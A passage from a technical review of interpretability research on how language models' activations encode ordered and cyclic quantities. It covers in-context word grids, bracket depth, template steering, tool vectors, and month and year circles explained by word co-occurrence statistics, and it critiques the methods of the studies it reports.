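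Ransome also found support for mixing when he compared the planes in which the grid appeared across different prompts. When he kept the same 16 words but moved them to new places, the planes had almost nothing in common. This makes sense if the plane depends on which words are mixed together. A model with a general-purpose map might instead place any grid in the same few directions.

### Using the grid for another task

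A model that had learned a map should be able to answer other questions about it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it to respond. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

Their first experiment changed only how the prompt presented the walk. In one version, the walk began the model's reply, so the next word followed directly. In the other, the walk was part of the user's message, and the model had to name a valid next word in its answer. The models did well in the first version and poorly in the second, even though their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both. Longer walks didn't help.

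Induction circuits offer a simple explanation for the difference. An induction head matches the current token to its earlier occurrences. When the walk ends and the reply begins, the current token is a formatting marker rather than a word from the grid, so the head has no word pair to complete.

The second experiment required the models to use the words' positions on the grid. After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten examples of a rule, such as a word followed by the word two rows below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. On the grid of 16 words, they reached about 40% accuracy for rules of one or two steps. For a one-step rule, a model that picks at random among neighbours it has seen would score 33%. When Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule itself can't explain all of the failure.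 The activations for words in the examples also reflected the grid less accurately than the activations for words in the walk.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better on lines but also failed on grids. Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, all from 2025, so the result may not hold for newer systems. The two Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt included the layout.

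These failures weaken the idea that a visible grid gives a model general knowledge of the layout. But a model could still use the grid to choose the next word during the walk, even if it can't use it later in the prompt.

### Evidence against pure copying

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-27B walks on a six-by-six grid of words. They inserted short test walks of five words and compared the scores for neighbours and non-neighbours at each step. No sequence of four words from the test walks had appeared earlier in the prompt. After a long walk, the model gave neighbours clearly higher scores. In a further condition, the exact test walk had already appeared once, which made almost no difference. They conclude that the model doesn't rely on copying alone.

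But an induction circuit copies pairs of words, and Hosseini and colleagues didn't exclude pairs. A six-by-six grid has 120 possible steps, counting both directions, so a walk of 1,024 tokens includes each step about 8.5 times on average. Showing the test walk once more adds one repetition of each of its four steps. A model that only copied pairs would also have done well on the new sequences and gained little from the extra repetition.

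The next experiment by Hosseini and colleagues is more convincing because copying exact word pairs from the prompt can't produce its result. Each place on a hidden four-by-four grid stood for four different words, and the prompt showed one of the four at random whenever the walk reached that place. The researchers excluded certain word pairs from the walk, although other words from the same two places did follow each other. The model predicted the excluded pairs much better after a long walk than after a short one, but less well than pairs it had seen.

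A looser form of copying might explain the model's predictions. The four words for each place had similar meanings, such as four animals or four foods. If a certain food followed one animal in the prompt, the model may predict the same food after another animal, without representing where either belongs on the grid. Hosseini and colleagues also found that successive activations followed a straighter path after long walks, but they didn't test whether the straightening affects the predictions.

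In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B both infers structure and copies pairs. They alternated segments of walks on a grid and a ring. With the same 16 words on both graphs and equal amounts of each walk, PCA showed the grid and the ring in separate directions. They say that an induction circuit would have produced a single blend. However, if a class mean includes a word's neighbours from both graphs, it contains both patterns, and PCA may well separate them. Their energy measure, which is lower when the match with the graph is better, also rose for the ring instead of falling, from 0.785 early in the prompt to 0.828 (± 0.076) at 1,400 tokens.

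They then ran two causal interventions. In the first, they took two prompts ending in the same word, one with a walk on the grid and one with a walk on the ring, and copied the activation at the last word from one to the other. An effect of 1 means that the prompt receiving the activation fully takes on the other prompt's preference between the graphs. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. By layer 30, the activation at the last word has nearly become the prediction, so copying it should transfer the answer however the model arrived at it.

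Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that, from layer 26 on, the copied activation also favoured neighbours that had never appeared next to the last word in the receiving prompt. They see this as evidence against simple replay of word pairs. But the prompt the activation came from did contain these pairs, each about 29 times on average in a grid walk of 1,400 tokens. The model could have retrieved them there before the researchers copied the activation.

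For the second intervention, they averaged activations over 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts and took the difference. Adding five times this difference to activations from new ring prompts moved the preference 45% of the way towards the grid. Random vectors of the same length, and differences calculated after shuffling the graph labels, had almost no effect. This is better evidence for a general signal, because the same vector was used on many prompts. The signal need not be a map, though. Inner words on a grid occur twice as often as corner words, while all words on a ring are equally frequent. If the words kept the same places across prompts, the vector could partly reflect these frequencies. The vector had much less effect on predictions for specific unseen pairs.

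### Demonstrations from other grids

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, including Park, returned to the problem of inert representations in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They asked models to find the word two steps to the right on a grid of fruit names, after walks of 48 to 80 steps. Before the question, they placed as many as 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples of the rule and correct answer. Each demonstration rearranged the fruits, so the model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier grid.

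The demonstrations improved accuracy in nine models from seven families, even when their graph had a different shape from the one in the question. In the three Qwen3 models that Matsutani and colleagues studied most closely, the demonstrations didn't make the grid clearer. The energy and the accuracy of a probe trained to decode which words were neighbours both stayed about the same. But the directions that contained the grid changed, so a probe trained on prompts without demonstrations worked less well on prompts that included them.

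The team then erased the grid directions and, for comparison, the same number of random directions. The difference in effect was larger with demonstrations than without, which suggests that the model relied more on the grid when it had demonstrations. The activations for the fruits in the examples also matched the grid better. The models therefore used equally clear grids to different degrees, which neither the energy nor the probe would have shown.

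Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't rule out damage to other useful information. They also say that better use of the grid explains only part of the improvement. Some of it may come from shortcuts, such as eliminating unlikely candidates.

### What each side can still claim

Arditi's explanation is still the simplest for the original task. Copying pairs is enough to solve it, removing the relevant heads causes most of the drop in performance, and mixing neighbours produces the right shape without a map. Park and colleagues can still claim that the prompt reorganises the activations and that changing the leading components changes predictions. Matsutani's results also suggest that models can use such a grid in a task that copying word pairs can't solve.

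The claim that the reorganisation enables the model to predict the next word has weaker support. It rests mainly on timing and on interventions that also change which word an activation represents. But Arditi has yet to explain the delay, and his experiments don't establish that the grid is only a by-product. None of the experiments tests whether the model can infer a single hidden connection in an ordinary word grid from the rest of the layout. A model with a map of the grid could infer that connection even though an induction circuit would have no such pair to copy.

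## Prompt templates and ordered labels

Because the word grids were random, any order in the plot had to come from the prompt. Most sweeps lack this safeguard because their values are already ordered before the experiment begins. Researchers build these sweeps from templates or from running text in which each token has an ordered label, such as the number of brackets still open at that point. A template keeps the wording fixed, but the curve may be specific to that sentence. Labelled text is more varied, but anything that tends to change with the label also affects the class means.

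### Brackets, tables and numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Saksham Bassi and Sharvi Tomar ran code, tables and web text through three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. At each layer, they trained a probe on 4,000 labelled tokens, tested it on 1,000 others, and applied PCA to the class means. Half of the bracket sequences came from real code, while the other half and all of the tables were artificial. They labelled numbers by order of magnitude, with 0 for numbers below 10, 1 for 10 to 99, and so on.

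| Label | Values | Best probe result on new tokens | Components for 90% of class-mean variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–99.6% correct | 1 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 3–4 in Gemma, 1 in Qwen's middle layers |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3, but 1 in Qwen's middle layers |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

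Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column each form a one-dimensional manifold, with class means that lie along a single smooth line or curve. Their other results make this doubtful for bracket depth. The probes classified at least 99% of the training tokens correctly, but only 53% to 57% of new ones. Guessing evenly among the eleven depths would get 9% right, though always guessing a common depth could do better. Bassi and Tomar attribute the gap between training and new tokens to the probes learning which bracket characters go with which depths in the training data, a shortcut.

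At layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the class means for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the mean for depth 0 points in a different one. The deeper levels may still have some order among themselves, because vectors with a large part in common can differ slightly and still point in nearly the same direction. But the first component could reach 90% without that order.

### One outlier is enough

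Suppose ten unstructured class means each lie at distance 1 from their common centre, and an eleventh lies at distance 10 from that centre, at right angles to the differences among the ten. The overall mean then lies 10/11 of a unit from the centre, towards the outlier. Along this direction, the ten ordinary means each score −0.91 and the outlier scores 9.09. The squared scores add up to 90.9, and the differences among the ten add another 10. The first component therefore accounts for 90.9/100.9, or 90%, of the variance.

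With k ordinary means at squared distance r² from their centre and an outlier at distance D, the share is

D²/(D² + (k + 1)r²).

For eleven means with r = 1, an outlier at distance 5 gives the first component 69% of the variance, and one at distance 3.3 gives it about 50%. Ten of the eleven classes have the same score on this component, so it contains no order. Without the outlier, its share would fall to 11%. Repeating the PCA without depth 0 would show how much order the deeper levels have.

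An outlier could also explain what Bassi and Tomar found in the attention heads. They passed the class means through each head's query weights, correlated the pairwise distances before and after, and defined "twist" as one minus that correlation. For bracket depth, the twist never exceeded 0.13, so they inferred that the depths are already arranged before they reach the heads, which only read them out. In the outlier example, the 10 distances to the outlier are about 10 and the other 45 are about 1.5. A head could scramble those 45 and still keep the correlation close to 1, as long as the outlier stayed far away.

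In Qwen, the first component's share reaches at least 95% at some layer for bracket depth, indentation, table row and even order of magnitude, whose class means have no clear order. For indentation and table row, the share rises suddenly. One outlying class could cause this. For example, tokens at the start of a text usually have the label 0, so class 0 could be an outlier if a few of these tokens in each text had unusually large activations.

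### Depth in the embeddings

The first component already holds 65% to 78% of the variance for bracket depth in the embeddings, before any attention head has moved information between tokens. At this stage, the class means can differ only because different depths contain different mixtures of tokens. An opening bracket has the same embedding at depth 1 as at depth 7, since the embedding can't reflect the brackets before it. This contradicts Bassi and Tomar's explanation that a token's identity directly encodes its depth.

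Two kinds of token are enough to put all the class means on a line. Suppose that a share p of the tokens at some depth are opening brackets with average embedding o, and the rest are closing brackets with average embedding c. If these two averages are the same at every depth, the class mean is

c + p(o − c),

which always lies on the line from c to o. Suppose also that the label counts the bracket itself. An opening bracket then has a depth of at least 1, so depth 0 contains only closing brackets and lies at one end of the line. The greatest depth contains only opening brackets and lies at the other end. A direction that merely separates opening from closing brackets would then look like a direction for depth.

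Bassi and Tomar also used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express each activation as a sum of a few learned features. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature responded sharply at depth 0, one rose with depth, and one peaked at the greatest depth. A model that tracks depth could have such features, but so could one that only represents what kind of bracket the current one is. Comparing opening brackets of a single type at different depths would distinguish the two explanations.

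### Decodable numbers without a curve

Order of magnitude shows the reverse pattern, with probes recovering it fairly well from new tokens even though the class means don't line up in order. None of the top 20 autoencoder features in either Gemma model rises or falls steadily with magnitude. The means do have some structure, since the first component generally holds 40% to 62% of the variance, compared with 12.5% for nine unstructured means. Some of this structure may come from subject matter. For example, a four-digit number in web text is often a year, while a seven-digit number is more likely to be a population or a sum of money.

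Cacioli put numbers into fixed sentences and did find class means ordered by log N. He also used different models, so the text may not be the only reason his result differs.

### What the subspace ablation tests

Bassi and Tomar tested whether the leading components matter by replacing a token's activation along the first three components with that of a token with a different label. In Qwen, this lowered the bracket probe's accuracy from 46% to 5%. Doing the same along three random directions changed it by 0.1 percentage points.

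The experiment shows that the information the probe reads is concentrated in these components. This is not very surprising, because PCA selected them for containing the largest differences between class means, and the swap gives the probe another token's values. The result also doesn't depend on a curve, since the order-of-magnitude probe's performance dropped a lot too. The researchers measured only the probe's output, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the information. They acknowledge this and leave open whether the swap would change what the model writes.

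### Curves from a single sentence

Templates tend to produce cleaner curves than labelled text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) built six sets of prompts from templates and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B, always taking the last token's activation after layer 19. Three other sets, for formality, sentence length and political bias, came from existing or rewritten texts. The table's last column lists the outputs they tracked when they later changed the activations.

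| Quantity | Template | Prompts | Reported shape | Outputs tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | The hex code [code] is for the color | about 900 | paraboloid | red to purple |
| Temperature | Today it's [number] degrees Fahrenheit outside | 150 | line | freezing to burning |
| Age | They are [number] years old. | 99 | line | young, middle, old, elderly |
| Location | The geographical coordinates [numbers] are in the country of | about 4,000 | tree | none |
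| Weekday | It's [time] on [day] | 420 | circle | the seven days |
| Year | The date is [year] | 199 | helix | 17 to 21 |

A hex code is a six-character code for a colour on a screen. In the colour plot, hue runs around a circle and lightness forms a second dimension.

The last token of the temperature template is always "outside", so its activation can vary only through what attention carries over from the number. Keeping the rest of the sentence fixed removes many nuisance variables, but the number's digits and token count still vary. The weekday template controls nuisance variables better because each day appears with many different times.

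For the year template, most of the sparse autoencoders learned features for the decade and features that become active every ten years, in step with the last digit. Some of the structure among the years therefore follows decimal notation, a nuisance variable that a sweep of consecutive years can't separate from a year's place in history.

### Steering within the template

Bhalla and colleagues then tested whether these activations affect the model's output. They divided each sweep into five to ten bins and averaged the activations in each bin, using the principal components that hold 90% of the variance. They took a prompt near the middle of the sweep and, for most quantities, added a short ending, such as ", which is" for temperature. As they shifted the prompt's activation in small steps from one bin average to the next, the probabilities of the tracked words changed smoothly and predictably.

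This is good evidence that the model uses information in these components to describe a temperature or name a colour, but weaker evidence that the curve matters. Shifting a prompt from one bin average to another roughly recreates the activation that the same template would produce with a different value. The researchers also went through the averages in order, so the descriptions should come out in order too. If they had scrambled the averages, each one would probably still have produced its own word, just in the scrambled order.

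All the steering tests that Bhalla and colleagues describe start from the template that produced the curve. They don't report using the weather curve to change what the model says about, for example, the temperature of an oven. Without such a test, the results don't show that the model has a general variable for temperature.

### Following the curve or cutting across it

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) adds a comparison that Bhalla and colleagues don't make, between the path and a straight line joining two distant values. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They grouped the activations after layer 28 by the correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.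 This improves on a template with a single slot, because prompts with the same label can contain different days and numbers.

In one experiment, researchers drew a smooth curve through the class means in their known order, then replaced the model's activation with points along either the curve or the straight line between its ends. Along the curve from Tuesday to Friday, the model's answer moved through Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, probability tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day.

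The next table gives two measures. The first is how far the outputs strayed from a similar curve drawn through the model's normal answers, so lower values mean more natural outputs. The second is how well distances between activations correlate with distances along that curve of answers.

| Task | Straying: curve | Straying: straight line | Correlation: along the curve | Correlation: straight-line distance |
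|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

If the later layers read an age from a single linear coordinate, moving in a straight line from 36 to 91 should produce the ages in between, but it does not. Hindupur and colleagues found that one direction was enough to change the answer when a model compared two numbers, whereas naming a particular age, letter or day evidently requires more than that. However, at layer 28 of 32, much of the answer may already be in place, and different answers need different output words.

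The high correlations along the curve are less impressive, because the researchers supplied the order. Suppose the class means for the 26 letters were all equally far apart, and the model's answers were all equally distinct from one another. Curves drawn through each set in alphabetical order would have equal steps, so the distance from B to F along either curve would be about four steps, and the two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly. The same would happen with any other order, as long as both curves used it.

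Similarly, a curve through the class means passes through Wednesday and Thursday on its way from Tuesday to Friday because the researchers drew it in that order. To test whether the order matters, they could draw both curves through the same scrambled sequence of days. If steering along the scrambled curve strayed just as little, the benefit would come from passing through class means, whatever their order. The straight-line distances don't depend on a supplied order, and their correlations of 0.36 to 0.89 suggest that values with similar answers have somewhat similar activations.

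Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path through the model's normal answers and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than a straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This supports their claim more strongly than the distance correlations do, because the search could have found quite different activations with the same output. But the researchers again chose the order of the answers in the target path.

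The researchers repeated the comparison in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, but they calculated the network's "behaviour" from the distances between its activations and the class means, so the two were bound to be related. The video frames are better evidence. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car drove smoothly uphill, while moving them along the straight line produced a blurred car or one in an ambiguous position.

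In the language-model experiments, the class means and the steered prompts came from the same task. The researchers note that "synthetic, template-based text" let them isolate each quantity, and that natural text will be harder. Both studies examined ages in Llama-3.1-8B, so a simple first step would be to collect activations at the same layer for "They are [number] years old" and for questions about how old Bob is, then test whether the curve from one changes the model's answer in the other.

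### Shapes chosen in advance

The leading principal components may not contain the quantity of interest. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, therefore start from a shape and look for it in the activations. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Shape Happens*. The researcher chooses a rule for the distance d between any two labels, such as the distance between two dates on a circle. The method then searches for a linear map W, usually into three dimensions, that minimises

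Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²,

where x is an activation and y its label. A score on new prompts measures how well the mapped distances match the chosen shape. Tiblias and colleagues tried seven shapes, including lines, circles, semicircles and separate clusters.

The prompts were short texts about three people, with randomly chosen names, actions and times. In one task, each person had a different birth date and the model had to complete "The oldest is". The label was the oldest person's birth date. In most models, a circle fitted these labels best at the end of the prompt. When the context was similar but the question was about seasons, clusters fitted best.

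The question comes after the dates, so it can't affect the activations at the date tokens. It must instead change which information from those activations reaches the end of the prompt. When a template includes a question, a curve at the last token can therefore reflect the question as much as the quantity.

The wording of the prompts may be a simpler explanation for the season clusters. One season question reads "The only person born in spring is". If other prompts name other seasons, the final activations could form four groups just because a season's name appears a few tokens earlier. The scores fit this explanation. In the three models without instruction training, the season clusters scored 6.8 to 8.4 and the date circles scored 2.1 to 3.1, on a logarithmic scale where higher means a closer fit.

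Several shapes often fitted the same activations almost equally well. Tiblias and colleagues had to resample the data 500 times to find a clear best fit, and they suggest that models may hold more than one valid geometry at once. Another possible reason is the freedom of the linear map W. If the activations for a few values are far enough apart, W can place them on a line, a circle or the corners of a pyramid, just as a probe could assign any numbers to the five overlapping stimuli. New prompts with the same values would then fit as well.

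To guard against such fits, the researchers repeated the analysis with random labels. For durations, scores fell from between 2.2 and 2.6 to about 0.5. This shows that the method doesn't fit pure noise. It shows that the method doesn't fit arbitrary arrangements of the values only if every prompt with the same duration got the same random label, because no shape can predict labels that vary from prompt to prompt.

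The choice of values can also affect the result. Durations and frequencies fitted a logarithmic line best, with the step from days to weeks about as long as the step from months to years. But the researchers had spaced the labels logarithmically, so they say the compression may be an artefact of their dataset.

Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the first-layer activation at the date. Noise in fewer than 100 random directions had no detectable effect on the model's accuracy, but noise in as few as two of the directions found by their method lowered it. The model clearly needs those directions to distinguish dates, but the test doesn't show that it needs the dates to be arranged in a circle. Any noise that makes one date's activation resemble another's should lower accuracy, however the dates are arranged.

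### The same prompt with other requests

Labels without any order can also produce a low-dimensional plot. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between tools, external functions such as a weather service or a calculator. Each prompt lists tools, gives a user's request, and begins the answer so that the next word must be the name of a tool. For each tool, the researchers averaged the activations at this point over two or three requests and called the result a tool vector.

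One analysis counts how many principal components hold 90% of the variance across the 15 tool vectors and compares that count with the count for random points. Fifteen random points in a high-dimensional space vary almost equally in 14 directions, so they need 13 components. Vectors from actual requests will usually need fewer, because similar subjects produce similar activations. A count below 13 is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the choice of tool.

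The study also includes a matched-prompt control, which keeps the list of 15 tools at the start of the prompt but replaces the requests with topics that don't need a tool. If the activations for these topics span about as few dimensions as those for the tool requests, the small number reflects the prompt and ordinary differences in subject. Even if they span more, we can't tell from the number of components what the components represent. Wu and colleagues use PCA only as an illustration.

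The same comparison would work for the temperature template. "Today it's bus number [number] that stops outside" has the same numbers and last word but doesn't mention temperature. If the activations it produced followed the same curve, the curve would come from the numbers rather than temperature.

The tool vectors may identify the right tool only because the activation reflects the subject of the user's request. On a standard benchmark, choosing the tool vector closest to the activation identified the right tool in 53% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. A separate text encoder given only the request, without the list of tools, reached 81%.

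Wu and colleagues tested this with steering, adding the difference between two tool vectors to the activation for a new request. In eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, while random changes of the same length switched at most 3 of 210 in the models they tested. At the last layer, such a change could work simply by making the tool's name more likely. But in the middle layers of three models, 92% to 100% of the switches remained after the researchers removed the part of the change that directly favours tool names.

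Steering also worked between airline tools that shared one topic, in 52% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and 44% for Qwen 3 4B. This is better evidence than PCA or decoding that the models represent the choice of tool. The result didn't hold for every set of tools. On a list with three functions in each of five subject areas, the tool vectors steered these two models and Llama 3.1 8B no better than subject-area averages did. Steering between two functions in the same area failed for every sampled pair.

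## Months and years

A template makes neighbouring prompts similar at the time of the experiment, but the words "January" and "February" are already similar because the texts that a model learns from use them in similar ways. That similarity is enough to produce a circle of months and a curve of years, even in simple models that learn only from which words occur near each other. It is harder to establish whether a large language model uses the circle, for instance to work out which month comes six months after August.

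### Circles and a time line

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these shapes without choosing a quantity in advance. They took the features of sparse autoencoders and grouped those that point in similar directions. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from its features alone and applied PCA. In GPT-2, the weekdays lay in order around a circle in one group, the months lay in order around a circle in another, and the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in a third. They also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

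The circles usually appear in the second and third components, because the first mainly reflects how strongly the group responds. The team first picked out the three groups by eye, then scored all 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on how hard their activations are to split into simpler parts. The three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines what it means for such a shape to represent a concept. It treats a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates around a year. Each value should correspond to exactly one direction in activation space, and that direction should change continuously with the value. The activations then form a loop if the values form a loop, and an unbroken curve if the values form a line.

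Their second assumption is that the activations for two nearby values at distance d have a cosine similarity of about 1 − cd², for some constant c. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so here it is about 2cd², and the distance is about √(2c) · d. Adding up many small steps shows that the length along the curve is proportional to the distance between the values, but the straight-line distance between activations is not, because the curve bends.

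In an OpenAI model's embeddings of the 365 dates, path length correlated at 0.97 with the interval between dates. Path length grows roughly in proportion to the interval whenever similarity depends only on the interval, so a high correlation is fairly easy to get.

Equal spacing also failed for the years in GPT-2. The years lie along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the gaps between recent years are larger. Path length fits much better if a year's position is the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues tried the logarithm after equal spacing had failed, so the good fit (a correlation of 0.99) is partly a result of that choice.

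They also found that the loops of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B bend up and down along the third principal component, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

### From word counts to waves

Karkada and colleagues explain both the circles and the bends from word counts. They start with word embeddings, the vectors produced by simple models such as word2vec, which assign one fixed vector to each word and learn only from which words appear close together. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j appear within a short distance of each other. The table that matters is

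M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

An entry in the table M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if three times as often, and −1 if a third as often. Training produces word vectors whose dot products approximately match this table. With a limited number of dimensions, the best match uses the leading eigenvectors of M, scaled as in PCA.

Karkada and colleagues then assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December. They checked this on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and found that the entries for both months and years fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. The months' part of the table is therefore a similarity kernel on a ring, and the years' part is a kernel on a line. The eigenvectors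 of such kernels are waves. The waves for months complete a whole number of cycles per year and form a closed loop, while those for years form an open curve.

The eigenvalue formula for the exponential kernel also gives the size of each wave. Karkada and colleagues let the year run from −1 to 1, so a wave with n cycles per year has the wavenumber πn, and the variance along each of its two components is proportional to

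2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²).

When σ = 1, the kernel's reach is six months, and the first harmonic has (1 + 4π²)/(1 + π²) = 3.7 times the variance of the second. This formula assumes a continuous year. With twelve discrete months, the ratio is 3.5, and the variance divides as follows.

| Cycles per year | Components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 61% |
| 2 | 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 6% |
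| 5 | 2 | 5% |
| 6 | 1 | 2% |

The first two components form the circle and hold 61% of the variance, compared with the 18% they would hold if the months had no structure. The third component goes up and down twice per year, so in three dimensions the circle bends into a saddle shape, like the rim of a Pringles crisp. This accounts for the bending that Modell and colleagues saw. For an open line, such as the years, with the same kernel width, the first component has only about 2.3 times the variance of the second, so the arch is relatively more prominent for years than the saddle is for months.

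Karkada and colleagues estimated the kernel from the word counts and compared the predicted curves with the actual embeddings. The waves' frequencies and relative sizes agreed well, but their absolute sizes typically didn't. One reason is that the table for real text also has negative eigenvalues, which the simple theory leaves out.

The exceptions also have plausible explanations in the text. "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb, and the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at great length. The theory explains the stretched spacing of recent years in GPT-2 less well, because all steps from one year to the next would be equally long if only the interval mattered.

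Activations from Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter transformer, formed the same shapes for the prompts "The month of the year is" and "In the year", each followed by a value. "May" now appeared in its expected place among the months, because the context makes clear that it is a month. The year prompts also introduced a nuisance variable. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into single digits, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations. In a similar sweep over US states, the first component mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and the team left it out of the maps.

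### A circle without pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues then tested whether the circle depends on months occurring together. They set the table's entry for every pair of months to the value expected by chance and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They describe this change as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, although they changed the table rather than the text. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them closely matched the original entries.

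The information must have come from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach" and "hurricane". Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, a quantity that doesn't appear in the text but affects it, in this case the time of year t. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

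where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)).

For example, suppose g is a cosine with height 0.8. K is then a cosine with height 0.32, so two words with the same peak time occur together 32% more often than they would by chance, and two words from opposite seasons occur together 32% less often. As the theory requires, how often any two seasonal words in the vocabulary occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between their peak times.

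This explains why deleting the months' entries has so little effect. With N seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the eigenvalue of the yearly wave is proportional to N. The block of entries for the twelve months contributes only what twelve words would, or 12/N of the total. With 1,200 seasonal words, that is 1%. The embeddings also have fewer dimensions than there are words, so they keep the large shared patterns and lose exceptions such as the gap left by the deletion. With as many dimensions as words, they could match the table closely enough to reproduce the gap.

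In a smaller test, the researchers combined the twelve months with ten seasonal words, again with the entries between months deleted, and the circle reappeared. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't restore the order of the months. Because the researchers had chosen the seasonal words by how strongly they relate to the month embeddings, a sharp contrast with the number words was likely. Words drawn at random also helped, but more slowly.

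These tests apply to word embeddings. Nobody retrained Gemma on altered text, so the evidence for the language model is that its shapes match those predicted from word counts. The match is still strong, because the counts predict several features of the shapes at once.

### Chords and stars

In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. A symmetry here is a set of changes, such as moving every month forward by one, that leave the co-occurrence table unchanged. They prove that each symmetry has its own basic patterns, which replace the waves. The word counts determine only how large each pattern is.

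The earlier result for the months also appeared in a much smaller text of 17 million words. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions in the first four components averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

The second case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up or down by the same amount barely changes which chords occur close together, and the same is true of a mirror operation that exchanges major and minor. A table of co-occurrences with exactly these symmetries accounts for 82% of the variation in the real table. The main pattern is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory in which the neighbours of C are F and G. A step of a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns 30 degrees around this circle, while a step of one semitone turns 150 degrees. Bach often puts chords a fifth apart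 close together, so the largest wave isn't the slowest one along the keyboard. An experimenter who plotted the chords in order of pitch would see a star instead of a smooth loop.

The third case is the positions of 188 stars and constellations, which other researchers had found on a sphere in the activations of several language models. The theory predicts this sphere, and a series of finer patterns on it, if similarity depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky. Storan and colleagues found both in Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. They also found the sphere in word counts from astronomy books, but it was much less clear, with an average cosine of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled objects. They used only the four books, out of 24, whose word counts already correlated with positions in the sky, so this is not an independent test. Their simulations suggest that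 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would make the pattern as clear as in the model.

The theorems cover only groups of words whose statistics have a symmetry, and most words probably don't belong to such a group. They also apply to word embeddings, not directly to activations. Storan and colleagues used the similarities between Mistral's activations in place of word counts. The good fit therefore shows that the activations have the symmetry, but it is still an inference that the symmetry comes from the training text.

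### By-product or representation of time

On one reading, the circle is a by-product of word statistics. A word embedding model produces it despite having no layers that could add months. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, but when Engels and colleagues gave it problems such as "Two days from Monday is", it got only 8 of 49 right for weekdays and 10 of 144 for months. Random guessing would get 7 and 12 right on average. A researcher could predict GPT-2's circles from word counts alone, without testing what the model can do.

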